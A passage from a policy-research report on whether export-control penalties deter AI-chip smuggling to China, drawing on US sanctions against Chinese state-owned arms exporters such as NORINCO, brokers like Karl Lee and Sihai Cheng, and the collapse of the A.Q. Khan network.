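For a state-linked supplier, its own government's attitude matters most. That government can protect the company from the consequences of foreign penalties if it approves of a sale, or order the company to stop the sale if it changes its mind. On this view, American officials should spend less effort on punishing the company and more on giving its government a reason to intervene.

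The political scientist Anupam Srivastava set out this case in 2005, in the Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls*, after years of repeated US sanctions on Chinese firms for missile-related sales. He described China's behaviour as a "bargain-embedded approach", meaning that it complied with nonproliferation rules narrowly and tactically, and treated compliance as something it could trade. By then China had written export control laws close to international standards, but it still let some sensitive sales go through.

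Srivastava thought that the United States and its allies could use China's ambitions to get a firmer commitment. China wanted foreign companies to bring it advanced technology, and they would be more willing to do so if China could keep the technology secure. China also wanted to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate limits on missile exports, and to have the European Union lift an arms embargo. Srivastava suggested that European governments could quietly make better export enforcement a condition of lifting it. Each of these goals was worth far more to Beijing than any one arms exporter's American business.

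His account also shows why a government's consent may not be enough if it struggles to detect the trade it wants to stop. Chinese agencies had overlapping powers, published almost nothing about their cases and relied mainly on foreign intelligence to find illegal shipments. Some border posts lacked basic scanning equipment, and corruption was widespread. Grunewald and Fist describe the same difficulty with detection at BIS.

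The bargaining problem is partly reversed for AI chips because China is now the destination, not the supplier. In the missile cases, Washington asked China to give up some exports. Now it would be asking China to refuse goods that Chinese companies badly want. Beijing does seem able to control what enters the country when it has a reason to, since hundreds of thousands of licensed H200s waited in Hong Kong in 2026 until Beijing let them in. But its reasons for holding back legal imports have little to do with helping American enforcement.

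The more promising targets are the governments of places where the servers are made or through which they pass. Lutnick said in March 2025 that the administration would try to include export controls in its trade deals, so that other countries would adopt licensing rules like the American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reports that Taiwan has since moved towards five-year prison terms for illicit exports of AI servers to China, after a tariff agreement with Washington.

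Such pressure can also cause resentment. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, about a Biden-era plan to ration AI chips among most of the world's countries, warned that governments that had tolerated American controls on China might reconsider once the same controls applied to them. The Trump administration withdrew that plan, but in November 2026 it introduced new licence requirements for several of the countries whose police and customs officers it needs.

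### What careful companies pay

Chip companies object that heavy penalties fall on the firms that are easiest to find, most of which are trying to obey the law. Nvidia has said that illegal trade would be "a burden on our business, not a benefit". The American semiconductor industry's trade association, as cited by Grunewald and Fist, says some of its members verify customers' addresses, forbid resale in their contracts, audit distributors and let employees report smuggling anonymously. Grunewald and Fist consider these measures helpful but too limited, because most smuggling probably happens after a distributor has sold the chips.

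The worry is that large fines could also stop lawful sales. Suppose a distributor earns $300,000 on each $10 million order, and one order in a hundred is secretly bound for China. The distributor can't tell which one, but BIS always discovers it and fines the distributor. A fine of twice the order's value costs the distributor an average of $200,000 per order, so it keeps selling. A fine of four times the value costs an average of $400,000 per order, so it stops taking these orders, including the 99 in every hundred that are lawful.

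If a reliable check were available for $100,000 per order, the distributor would instead pay for it under either fine, refuse the false customer and keep the rest of its business. The industry's objection is therefore stronger when a company cannot identify its real customer at a reasonable price than when it could but prefers not to.

The quality of official guidance affects that price. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) observes that fines have risen while government training and outreach have slowed. *BIS Export Controls* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, finds that BIS engaged less with the public and processed licences more slowly between early 2025 and mid-2026, and attributes this partly to staff turnover and a government shutdown. The slowdown followed rapid rule-making. In early 2025, CSIS estimated that the rules had grown by several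 hundred pages in 30 months.

Rules can also disrupt companies that nobody suspects of diversion. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, chip designers based in some countries, including Israel, face immediate trouble getting advanced chips made unless BIS has already approved them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Lambda Research, an American maker of optical design software, agreed to pay $2 million in October 2026 to settle 66 alleged violations. Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) explains that some involved ordinary commercial software and automatic updates that remained available to an existing customer after BIS had put that customer on the Entity List. Many small exporters could make that mistake. However, Lambda is an imperfect example of a careful firm because it had no written compliance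 procedures or trained staff, which led BIS to increase the penalty.

BIS has tried to separate mistakes from serious offences. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Higher Penalties, Other Measures Seek to Incentivize Export Compliance* describes a policy of settling some less serious cases without a fine if the company admits what it did and agrees to measures such as staff training. Chinese officials disagreed over a similar question in 2005. Srivastava found that one group wanted stiff penalties because it thought the new rules were clear enough to leave no excuse, while another thought companies needed more help to understand them.

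### Where the views fit together

Larger fines and better detection are compatible in principle, because the expected penalty is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. Kessler boasted of record fines and, in the same testimony, asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and the staff from 299 to 669. The Select Committee also recommended both larger fines and better detection. Fines can also help pay for detection. The whistleblower bill would put money from penalties into a fund for rewards and for running the programme. According to Peters, BIS enforcement cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution.

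In practice, heavier penalties and better detection compete for attention. Congress can raise the maximum fine without spending anything, but it has to fund additional inspectors every year. Heavier penalties can also make detection harder by giving suppliers more reason to hide diversion.

Some of the disagreement arises because each side has different suppliers in mind. Kessler and Schneier are thinking mainly of large companies with assets in the United States. The displacement argument fits brokers and shell companies better, because newcomers can replace them quickly but can't easily replace a major server maker. Srivastava was writing about a country whose largest arms exporters were state-owned. A heavy fine could make an American server maker more careful but have no effect on a trader in Shenzhen.

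If large companies become harder to deceive, smugglers may turn to small resellers abroad, where BIS depends on local police. BIS would also need those police to act on reports from Grunewald's whistleblowers. The cooperation of other governments could therefore become more important, but they might be less willing to help if the United States punishes their companies harshly.

### The questions that divide them

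Six disputes remain that evidence could help to settle.

- **Do state-linked suppliers respond to penalties?** Srivastava's argument implies that they respond mainly to their own government. If Chinese arms exporters changed their behaviour because sanctions cost them business, direct penalties deserve more credit than he gave them.
- **Does punishing a broker stop the trade or hand it to someone else?** An arrest may end one person's sales and still leave the total unchanged. The answer depends on how quickly customers find a replacement and how much more they have to pay.
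- **Do large companies change after a heavy fine?** Supporters of larger fines expect the punished company and its competitors to check their customers more thoroughly. Sceptics expect them to pay, hire more lawyers and carry on.
- **Does the severity of a penalty matter more than its certainty?** Doubling either has the same effect in the simple formula, but suppliers may ignore a huge fine that they consider unlikely.
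- **Will other governments help?** Many of the companies and shipments are beyond the reach of US officials, and the governments that can reach them have their own trade with China to protect.
- **Has diversion fallen as penalties have risen?** Epoch AI counts allegations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a quarter of the computing power that China is thought to have imported legally or made itself. Courts have not yet tested most of those allegations, and the true total could be higher or lower. Even a clear fall would need explaining, because legal H200 sales, Chinese-made chips and better concealment could each reduce the number of known cases.

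## Whether sanctions changed China's state-owned arms exporters

China's state-owned arms companies offer the closest historical test of how penalties affect state-linked suppliers. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, US officials accused several of them of selling missile and nuclear technology to Pakistan, Iran and other countries, and the United States sanctioned some of them repeatedly. By about 2010, most of them no longer appeared in new cases. It is hard to say whether sanctions were the reason, because in the same period China rewrote its export rules, the companies found civilian customers, and private traders took over much of the business.

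### Four companies and what they sold

Much of the trade began because companies needed customers. In the early 1980s Beijing cut its support for the defence industry and let more companies export. Many state-owned firms then needed foreign buyers to stay in business, according to *From Proliferator to Model Citizen* (Lieggi, 2010). Other sales were clearly government decisions. When China sold Saudi Arabia 36 intermediate-range missiles in the late 1980s, it also helped build two missile bases and sent military staff to train the Saudis, according to *Hearing on China's Nuclear Forces* (Lincy, 2021).

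The table below covers four of the best-known exporters. Its sources are Lincy, the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (2015), and Salisbury and Jones's *Exploring the Changing Role of Chinese Entities in WMD Proliferation* (2016), the fullest study of why the trade changed.

| Company | Main business | Alleged supplies | US response |
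|---|---|---|---|
| NORINCO | Weapons and civilian goods | Speciality steel for Iran's missiles, October 2002 | Eight sanctions in 2002–2005, including a two-year import ban |
| CPMIEC | Selling missiles made by other state-owned firms | M-11 missiles to Pakistan in the early 1990s, controlled missile goods to Iran | Sanctions in 1993 over the M-11 sales, Treasury sanctions on CPMIEC in 2006 |
| China National Nuclear Corporation | Nuclear fuel and reactors | 5,000 ring magnets to a Pakistani weapons laboratory, 1994–1995, through a subsidiary | Officials considered sanctions in 1996, and China made a new nonproliferation pledge |
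| Great Wall Industry | Satellite launches | Missile technology to Iran, 1990s and 2000s | Repeated sanctions, most recently in late 2004 by the time of a 2005 review |

Ring magnets stabilise the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and Pakistan was developing nuclear weapons when it received the magnets. Most of the allegations in the table are based on US intelligence that no court has tested, and the Chinese government denied several of them, including the steel sale.

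### What the sanctions cost

For a long time the sanctions cost the companies very little. According to the Washington Times (2003), earlier measures had usually amounted to a ban on US government contracts, and the countries concerned did little defence business with the United States anyway.

Punishment could also be slow and uncertain. China delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan in November 1992. The Clinton administration imposed sanctions the following year, but only for missile components, which carried lighter penalties than complete missiles. Critics accused officials of rewriting reports and demanding unusually strong evidence. In November 2000, eight years after the delivery, the administration concluded that Pakistan had received complete missiles, but it waived the sanctions in return for a Chinese promise not to help other countries build nuclear-capable missiles. Any exporter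 who followed the case could see that even a confirmed transfer might bring no further penalty.

NORINCO faced a heavier penalty. It allegedly sold the steel to Iran two months after China published its missile export rules. A Federal Register notice (2003) barred US agencies from buying from NORINCO or assisting it for two years, and required the Treasury to keep its goods out of the United States. The ban also covered NORINCO's subunits and successors, so the company could not escape it by renaming a division. The State Department (2003) later corrected the starting date from 9 May to 23 May 2003. The import ban expired two years later, and OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, removed the company from the relevant list.

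The import ban mattered because NORINCO had American customers. Salisbury and Jones report that its exports to the United States fell by $100 million a year under sanctions, and that company officials put the total cost at $200 million by 2006. The two figures are consistent if the officials were counting two years of lost sales. At a 10% margin, the lost profit on those sales would have been only about $20 million. NORINCO also had a reason to stress its losses, since it wanted Washington to lift the sanctions. After they ended in 2007, its American sales recovered to almost $70 million in 2009, and its products for that market included solar garden lanterns and wind turbines.

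In September 2003 Washington extended its penalties to the Chinese government. The State Department's *Imposition of Missile Proliferation Sanctions Against a Chinese Entity* (2003) followed a finding that NORINCO had contributed to missile proliferation. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States had already sanctioned the company twice that year. For two years, Beijing could not import goods on the international missile control list for its electronics, space or military aircraft industries, which in effect stopped American satellite exports to China. Although Washington was willing to do without NORINCO's goods, it waived for a year a matching ban on imports from those industries. Dawn's *Washington imposes sanctions on Beijing* reported that the administration called the waiver essential to US national security.

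### A decline in state-owned suppliers

Salisbury and Jones investigated whether state-owned companies had withdrawn from the trade. They read accounts of past cases, leaked US embassy cables and research on why companies obey regulations. They also attended compliance workshops in China and corresponded with a compliance official at a state-owned company. They used official notices to count the Chinese entities that the United States sanctioned each year from 1990 to 2014, and sorted them into state-owned firms, subsidiaries of state-owned firms, and private businesses. They counted a company once even if it was sanctioned under several laws at the same time, and counted a group of companies run by one person as a single entity.

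In the early peaks, 1993 and 1997, sanctions were spread fairly evenly among state-owned firms, their subsidiaries and private businesses. From 2002 the number of state-owned firms sanctioned fell gradually, reaching almost zero between 2009 and 2014. Sanctions on subsidiaries rose and fell before declining towards 2009, and there were no more until 2013. Private businesses showed no comparable improvement. The goods also changed from complete missile systems, reactors and production lines to components and dual-use materials. In May 2015 a senior State Department official told the Senate that China's state-owned firms no longer supplied such technology to Iran and North Korea, and that private high-technology companies had taken their place.

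Salisbury and Jones warn that nobody has a complete list of illicit transfers, and that a count of sanctions partly reflects how willing Washington is to impose them. John Bolton, who ran arms control policy at the State Department from 2001 to 2005, favoured sanctions, and their use rose by about 400% within three years. His successors relied on them less. The count also treats trivial and strategic sales equally, and much of the total for private suppliers after 2008 is linked to a single businessman, Li Fangwei.

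A general loss of interest in sanctions among US officials can't easily explain the whole pattern, because the figures for state-owned and private companies should then have fallen together. But officials may have become more reluctant to punish state-owned companies in particular. In August 2011 the state-owned exporter Wuhan Sanjiang shipped heavy vehicles to North Korea, which turned them into mobile missile launchers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Obama administration imposed no sanctions over the sale, so it is missing from the count for the years in which state-owned companies appear to have behaved best.

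### The fear of losing American customers

NORINCO is the main evidence that sanctions worked. Some state-owned firms only complained about American interference, but NORINCO, according to Lieggi, brought in outside experts to train its staff, worked with two Chinese ministries to improve its export checks, and began to present its compliance programme as a model for other companies. Its officials admitted to American diplomats that the sanctions had caused them a lot of trouble. Representatives of other state-owned firms said US sanctions had first made their companies interested in compliance programmes.

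A US listing can also hurt a firm's business outside the United States, because many international companies check potential partners against US lists and may refuse even lawful business with a listed firm. Salisbury and Jones cite a British survey in which more than a quarter of companies named fear of American blacklisting as a main reason for doing more than the law required.

NORINCO took years to change, however. After a further round of sanctions in December 2004, it offered to set up a compliance programme if Washington lifted the penalties, but Washington refused. Srivastava, writing for the Arms Control Association, saw the offer as another attempt to bargain, since NORINCO could simply have stopped the sales. In April 2007, an American embassy cable reported the company's claim that it was giving up sales to Iran. According to the cable, the employee in charge of those sales was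 angry about losing his bonuses and caused so much trouble that senior managers had to step in. A state-owned exporter can therefore have the same problem as a server maker whose salespeople earn commission on sales the company would rather refuse.

A compliance programme also doesn't prove that a firm complies. Staff who run such programmes at state-owned firms told Salisbury and Jones that they often struggle to get money and support from senior managers. NORINCO also kept trading with Iran through its subsidiary ZhenHua Oil, which reportedly began selling petrol there in 2009 and supplied up to a third of the country's petrol imports by early 2010. NORINCO may still have kept its word, because petrol is not missile technology, but its new caution applied to particular goods and not to Iran as a customer.

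NORINCO's executives said they also made the reforms because they wanted the world to see the company as responsible. Salisbury and Jones think reputation played a growing part but mattered less than the risk of sanctions. The two are hard to separate because a company with a bad reputation also loses customers. The executives said some of this to American diplomats, the people they most needed to impress.

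### Beijing's policy and its bargains

Beijing had stopped authorising sales of complete missile systems by the mid-1990s, so the United States' 2003 ban on NORINCO's goods cannot explain that change. Lieggi attributes the Chinese government's shift to American pressure in the 1990s, a growing belief in Beijing that the spread of such weapons threatened China too, and a desire for acceptance as a responsible power.

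In 2002 China replaced unpublished administrative orders with published regulations and control lists. State-owned firms first took an interest in compliance programmes at about that time, according to Evan Medeiros's book *Chasing the Dragon* (2005), which Salisbury and Jones cite. Beijing can also influence the companies directly. The Communist Party appoints the heads of the largest ones, and 27 bosses of state-owned firms sat on its Central Committee in 2013.

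The alleged steel sale suggests that the new rules were not enough on their own. Lieggi found that the licensing department at China's Ministry of Commerce had only eight to ten people working on licences, no more than in 2004. By 2008 China had announced penalties in only a handful of cases, so a state-owned exporter had more reason to fear punishment by the United States than by China.

China adopted some of its promises and rules while bargaining with the United States. In 1997 it promised not to start new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and President Clinton agreed to implement a deal letting American companies sell reactors to China. In return for China's 2000 missile pledge, the United States waived sanctions and promised to resume processing licences for satellite exports. That was valuable to Great Wall, which launched American satellites. China published its 2002 missile rules as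 the two governments prepared for a presidential summit.

These bargains had mixed results. Within months of the 2000 pledge, another Chinese company reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile components, and American officials complained that Beijing was exempting contracts signed before the pledge. The nuclear promises seem to have worked better. Lincy finds that China's state-owned firms no longer export fissile material, or equipment for making it, without requiring international safeguards. Subsidiaries of China National Nuclear Corporation have continued to build power reactors in Pakistan, with Beijing's open support and despite American objections. The company's exports have broadly matched what the Chinese government would allow.

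Sanctions and bargains are hard to tell apart because the threat of sanctions gave Washington something to bargain with. Iran's energy industry shows how the two can work together. In July 2010 a new US law threatened penalties against foreign companies that did business with the industry. By October Beijing had reportedly told its state-owned oil companies to slow their work there, and one of them withdrew its team from a large gas field. If those reports are right, Beijing restrained its companies before the United States had punished any of them under the new law.

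The growth of private business in China can't explain why NORINCO and China National Nuclear Corporation changed their conduct, because both firms continued to exist. Salisbury and Jones report that the number of state-owned and state-controlled enterprises in China fell from 64,700 in 1998 to 20,300 in 2010, while private industrial enterprises grew from 10,700 to 272,300. Private companies would therefore have taken a larger share of the illicit trade even if no state-owned firm had changed its behaviour. Their growth does help to explain why the trade continued. Government officials still estimated in 2013 that about 90% of the goods bound for the Iranian and North Korean weapons programmes travelled through China.

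### Companies with less to lose

If the fear of losing American customers made NORINCO more careful, companies without such customers should have carried on as before. CPMIEC is a plausible example because it specialises in missiles, which it is unlikely to have sold to American consumers. Salisbury and Jones attribute every sanction on a state-owned firm between 2006 and 2013 to CPMIEC, and they treat it as a case in which sanctions may have failed to deter. However, nobody has published figures for its American business. According to a US cable, one of its Iranian deals was also the work of an official acting on his own account, which would suggest poor internal control rather than a company decision to ignore the sanctions.

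Wuhan Sanjiang, the company that shipped the vehicles to North Korea, belongs to one of China's two big aerospace corporations. Lincy cites trade data showing that it sent defence-related goods to Pakistan's missile developers in 2014. In 2017 the US Treasury sanctioned it for selling more than $1 million of navigation equipment to an Iranian military electronics company. The State Department sanctioned it again in 2020 for supporting Iran's missile programme. Wuhan Sanjiang operated under the same Chinese export rules as NORINCO, so those rules alone cannot explain why NORINCO changed. The companies' American sales could explain the difference, but so could their management or their ties to the military.

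Chinese banks differed more clearly in how they responded to US pressure. In September 2011 a US Treasury official warned four of China's largest banks that they would lose access to the American banking system if they accepted payments from an Iranian insurer. By March 2012 one of the four had reportedly withdrawn from arranging finance for a pipeline from Iran to Pakistan. The Bank of Kunlun, which belongs to a state-owned oil company, kept handling transactions for Iranian banks, and the Treasury cut it off from the American banking system in July 2012. By November 2013 it reportedly held $22 billion in payments for Iranian oil.

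A large international bank needs access to dollars, but a smaller one can specialize in serving customers that other banks refuse. If a government controls both, it can let the smaller bank take the penalty, and sanctions would then deter the large bank without ending the trade.

Beijing probably ended the big transfers of complete weapons partly because of American pressure. Sanctions probably later changed the behaviour of a few companies that had American sales to protect. NORINCO is the strongest example of a company changing its behaviour because of sanctions, but one well-documented case is weak evidence for a general rule.

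### Threats against governments

Research on governments has found that threatening sanctions can be more effective than imposing them. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, studied countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, along with the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programmes. Miller finds that since the late 1970s, sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but the threat of them has deterred other governments from starting one. Governments that depend heavily on the United States for trade or security give up the idea early. Those that go ahead have little to lose, so the sanctions that Washington imposes usually fail.

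Miller's finding does not show that sanctions deter suppliers, because it is about national leaders deciding whether to seek nuclear weapons. A leader who seeks them risks the country's whole economy and its alliances. NORINCO's managers risked part of one company's sales, and their government did not depend on American protection.

The same reasoning could still apply to companies. Suppose ten state-owned firms consider selling missile parts. Six have American customers and decide against it for fear of sanctions. The other four go ahead and keep selling after they are sanctioned. Anyone who looked only at the sanctioned firms would conclude that sanctions never work, although the threat had stopped six out of ten. The Congressional Research Service reports that about half of the Chinese entities sanctioned under President George W. Bush were repeat offenders. Nobody knows how many other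 companies never sold anything because they feared the same treatment, so the repeat offenses alone don't show that sanctions failed.

The threat of sanctions is also less effective if compliance brings no relief. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that the United States has weakened its threats by continuing to punish governments that restrained their weapons programmes, as it did when it reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018. NORINCO eventually got relief, and its American sales recovered. If the sanctions had been permanent, its managers would have had less reason to give up their business with Iran.

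### The record since 2014

Salisbury and Jones's count ends in 2014, and later events make the withdrawal of state-owned firms look less complete. Besides Wuhan Sanjiang, the United States has sanctioned the arms trader Poly Technologies and academies of both big aerospace corporations. In 2021 Lincy told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that state-owned companies had generally improved but were selling armed drones abroad, including some in or near the class that the Missile Technology Control Regime restricts most tightly. The State Department's 2026 nonproliferation measures again included companies in China, though these may not be state-owned.

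The Wisconsin Project's *Proliferation to and from China Over Four Decades* finds that state-owned companies remain the main beneficiaries of sensitive American technology illegally exported to China. In the 1980s they often broke US rules themselves, in joint projects with American firms. By the 2010s the goods were more likely to reach them through several private intermediaries in different countries. A company can become more careful about its exports and still rely on others to obtain the goods it wants to import.

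### State-linked companies in the chip trade

A state-linked reseller of AI chips would be most like NORINCO if it had a large lawful business that depended on American parts or foreign customers. The threat of losing that business could outweigh the profit from diversion. A company that existed only to supply Chinese government laboratories would be more like the Bank of Kunlun. Sanctions could disrupt its payments and raise its costs, but it would have little lawful trade to protect. A buyer already on the Entity List has even less to lose from another listing, unless it believes good behaviour could get it removed.

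The chip trade is harder to deter with sanctions than arms sales to Iran were, because the Chinese government itself wants the chips. NORINCO's sales to Iran earned the company money but embarrassed a government that wanted better relations with Washington. If $200 million in lost sales cost NORINCO about $20 million in profit, Beijing could easily have compensated the company had it considered the Iranian business important enough. It has a stronger reason to protect a supplier of chips that its own laboratories need.

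The United States has more legal power over chips than it had over Chinese steel. It could sanction NORINCO for selling Chinese goods to Iran, but diverting American goods is a crime under US law. In December 2012 a Chinese nuclear construction company pleaded guilty in a US court to illegally exporting American epoxy coatings to a reactor in Pakistan. The Shanghai branch of an American paint maker had pleaded guilty in a related case two years earlier. Prosecutors can sometimes reach companies in China's nuclear industry, although a guilty plea does not show whether the company changed its behaviour afterwards.

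Better data could help separate these explanations. If the risk of losing American customers mattered most, the exporters with the largest US sales should have stopped first, and some should have returned to the trade after their sanctions ended. If orders from Beijing mattered more, exporters with and without American customers should have stopped at about the same time, probably after the Ministry of Commerce began to refuse more licences. If exporters stopped because of a bargain, the changes should have been limited to the goods it covered and clustered around summits and waivers. If reputation was the main concern, companies should have changed their behaviour after public accusations even when they lost no sales.

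Testing those predictions would require data on each exporter's yearly sales to the United States and to Iran, and on China's licensing decisions. For AI chips, researchers would need to compare state-linked companies that the United States had sanctioned with similar ones it had not. They would also have to track the end users' total purchases, because a state-owned reseller that stops selling chips may have passed its customers to a private one.

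## Whether penalties stop private brokers or replace them

The private traders who took over much of China's missile and nuclear supply business are a good test of the displacement argument, because most of them own little that the United States can seize and their customers can often find another trader.

A penalty can make a broker stop, but someone else may then take over the customers. The broker may also stay in business at a higher cost, often behind a company with a new name. A new front company is therefore weak evidence that a rival has taken over, because the old broker may own it. To tell these outcomes apart, investigators need to know who runs the new company and what the buyer now pays.

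Replacing a broker also takes time. Suppose a buyer relies on one broker at a time and needs three months to find another. If the authorities remove a broker every two years, the buyer goes without supplies for an eighth of the time. If they remove one every six months, the buyer goes without supplies half the time, even though it always finds a replacement.

### Karl Lee and Iran's missiles

Li Fangwei, better known as Karl Lee, is a businessman from the Chinese port of Dalian. US prosecutors accuse him of supplying Iran's missile makers with gyroscopes, special alloys and graphite, but he has never stood trial. Some grades of graphite can withstand the heat inside a rocket nozzle.

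Few brokers have faced as many penalties as Karl Lee. The table draws on King's College London's *Wanted* (2014), the Justice Department's 2014 announcement of charges, testimony published by Iran Watch, a website of the Wisconsin Project, and two later studies: *Karl Lee, where is he now?* (Liu, 2018) and *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023).

| Date | US action | What is known of the trade afterwards |
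|---|---|---|
| 2004 | State Department sanctions on his company, LIMMT | Lee became a major supplier to Iran |
| 2006 | Treasury sanctions on LIMMT | Front companies allegedly made more than 165 dollar transactions by 2014 |
| April 2009 | Treasury sanctions on Lee himself, and 118 criminal counts in New York | Sales allegedly continued |
| April 2014 | Federal charges, seizure of $6.9 million, a $5 million reward | Lee was "almost certainly" still active in 2018 |
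| May 2019 | The most recent of twelve State Department sanctions since 2010 | An associate allegedly sold graphite to Iran until September 2022 |

The 2014 measures were the most costly. US officials could not seize Lee's money in Chinese banks, but US law let prosecutors take an equivalent sum from the dollar accounts those banks held at American banks. The $6.9 million they seized was about four-fifths of the $8.5 million in dollar transactions described in the indictment. If all of those transactions were sales at a 50% markup, Lee's profit on them would have been about $2.8 million, and the seizure would have cost him more than twice that.

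He seems to have carried on anyway, likely in part because he had other business outside the dollar system. He could also protect himself from another seizure by using dollars less. When prosecutors later charged his associate Xiangjiang Qiao, they described only two dollar transfers, of several thousand dollars each, in 2020 and 2021. That would fit either a move away from dollars or a much smaller trade.

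There are other signs that the penalties hurt the network. Liu found that its companies brought a series of lawsuits in Chinese courts in 2015 and 2016, possibly to recover their losses. They typically sued Chinese firms for lost profits after those firms refused to complete a sale, either because of the proliferation risk or because local export control officials had intervened. The US government had put nine of Lee's Chinese suppliers on the Entity List in 2014, which may have made other suppliers more cautious.

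Changing company names, however, seems to have taken Lee little effort. Many of his front companies used LIMMT's address or a close variant of it. The United States listed eight more "entities" in 2014, but King's College London found only four companies behind them. Liu counted four successive versions of the network by 2018. Relatives and associates served as shareholders, lawyers and sales staff, and one registered shareholder was a dead woman believed to be Lee's mother.

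Beijing did little to stop him for most of this time. Its foreign ministry rejected the 2014 charges, according to RFE/RL, and objected to the United States using its own law to punish Chinese citizens. Iran Watch testified in 2021 that it had found no sign that the government had pressed him to give up the trade. The lawsuits suggest that local officials were sometimes less tolerant.

China may have imprisoned Lee in 2019, which the United States had been unable to do. A German documentary released in 2023 presented circumstantial evidence for this. His older brother could not reach him, and a neighbour said he was in jail. The business apparently continued without him. His younger brother owns 76% of its main graphite company, which employed at least eight people in 2023. The film crew had found the company's factory deserted and rusting in August 2021, but Krzyzaniak points to a satellite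 image from that October showing a truck beside the warehouse.

Lee therefore appears to have continued at a higher cost until 2019, and then people he already worked with took over. His customers did not need to find a new broker because the factory, company and contacts were still there.

### Brokers who travel

Sihai Cheng, another Chinese trader, supplied an Iranian firm involved in uranium enrichment from 2005 to 2012. His goods included hundreds of American pressure transducers, which centrifuges need, and he obtained them with help from employees at the manufacturer's Chinese subsidiary. He was arrested in London in 2014, and a US court later sentenced him to nine years in prison. In testimony, Iran Watch credited the arrest with ending the scheme, but the known sales had stopped two years earlier, so something else may have interrupted them.

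US prosecutors accused Zongcheng Yi of a similar trade between 2008 and 2011, but he apparently stayed in China. In August 2020 they moved to drop the case, probably to avoid spending more money on a fugitive they were unlikely to catch. Cheng and Yi sold similar goods to the same country and had the same government's backing, but Cheng exposed himself to arrest by traveling to a country that would extradite him.

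*The Long Arm*, a Belfer Center study of how US agents pursue suppliers abroad, describes agents luring suspects to places where they can be arrested. Interpol notices also make travel risky for anyone under indictment, even brokers who are never caught. But an arrest usually leaves part of the network in place. American agents caught Nicholas Kaiga, a Belgian who bought controlled aluminium tubes for an Iranian partner, but could not act against the partner's front companies in Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. The Belfer Center warns that networks can rebuild through such companies.

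The arrests stopped Cheng and Kaiga themselves, but there is no good evidence about who supplied their customers afterwards, so neither case shows whether the trade stopped too.

### How the Khan network ended

The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan led his country's uranium enrichment project and then sold its technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network had more than 50 key people in several countries, according to *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* (Albright and Rietz). *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (Perkovich 2006) describes most of the central figures as well-to-do Westerners who exploited gaps in export law, mainly out of greed.

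An early conviction did not stop one of Khan's oldest suppliers, the Dutch businessman Henk Slebos. In 1985 a court sentenced Slebos to a year in prison for illegally exporting an oscilloscope bound for Pakistan. An appeals court reduced this to a suspended sentence and a fine of about $10,500. *Key Khan network middleman convicted* (Slijper, 2005) reports that Slebos's business continued during the prosecution. Twenty years later the court that had first sentenced him convicted him of five more illegal exports to Pakistan.

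Khan's network collapsed in 2003 and 2004. In June 2003 the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers who made centrifuge parts for Khan, signed a $1 million contract with a CIA front company. Later that year the United States and its partners seized centrifuge parts bound for Libya from the ship BBC China. Khan confessed publicly in February 2004. Most of the punishments came years later and were light (Albright and Rietz; Time, 2011; Swissinfo, *Tinner family avoids jail*; Expatica, 2008).

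| Member | Role | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan | Leader | House arrest and a pardon, with all restrictions lifted in 2009 |
| B. S. A. Tahir | Khan's chief middleman | No charges, but about four years in Malaysian detention |
| Urs and Marco Tinner | Centrifuge parts and expertise | 50 and 41 months, already served before the trial |
| Friedrich Tinner | Father of Urs and Marco, supplier since the 1970s | Two years, suspended |
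| Gotthard Lerch | Vacuum equipment for Libya's centrifuge plant | Five and a half years, of which he served about two |
| Gerhard Wisser | Construction of centrifuge equipment in South Africa | 18 years, suspended |

By September 2011 no member of the network was still in prison. Time blames this on weak laws and poor cooperation between governments. Much of what Tahir did was legal in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government refused to let him testify against Lerch in Germany. American and British intelligence agencies withheld evidence from German prosecutors. The Swiss government, under American pressure, destroyed most of its evidence against the Tinners.

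The courts don't seem to have taken much of the Tinners' money either. Swiss judges found that the family had received 25.6 million francs, nearly all of it from Tahir, and suspected that some was still hidden. The family's plea bargain included only relatively small fines.

American sanctions also came too late to explain the collapse of A.Q. Khan's network. The State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) covered 13 people and three companies, five years after Khan's confession. By then the department believed the network was "no longer operating", according to Dawn.

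The network shut down mainly because it was exposed, although fear of punishment helped bring about that exposure. The Swiss court concluded that the Tinners had cooperated with the CIA partly because they feared the consequences of refusing and partly because Tahir was slow to pay them. The threat of prison can therefore be useful even when few people go to prison, because it gives members of a network a reason to inform on the others. Albright and Rietz also see the eventual Swiss convictions as a deterrent to future nuclear smugglers. They may be right, but the convictions came eight years after the network had shut down.

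Khan's network was also hard to rebuild. It had promised Libya a complete centrifuge plant, which few engineers knew how to make. When Khan looked for a factory site, he rejected Dubai and Turkey because they lacked skilled workers, and South Africa because its history with nuclear weapons would have made imports of special metals look suspicious. Several of his partners had known him for decades, so a newcomer who could rent an office in Dubai still could not easily have replaced them.

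Khan's network also lost a customer when Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme. Iran kept buying, and Cheng began selling it centrifuge components in 2005. Khan had offered Libya a whole plant. Other brokers could supply individual parts, but neither Cheng nor Yi offered Iran a whole plant.

### Which North Korean suppliers to target

If a few brokers hold a network together, penalising those few could damage it far more than penalising many others. In *North Korea's Black Knights and Dark Networks* (2025), Mallory, Geneson and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, tested how well governments had chosen their targets. They used 12 years of reports by the United Nations experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea to map the organisations, people, ships and aircraft that helped it evade them in close to 140 countries.

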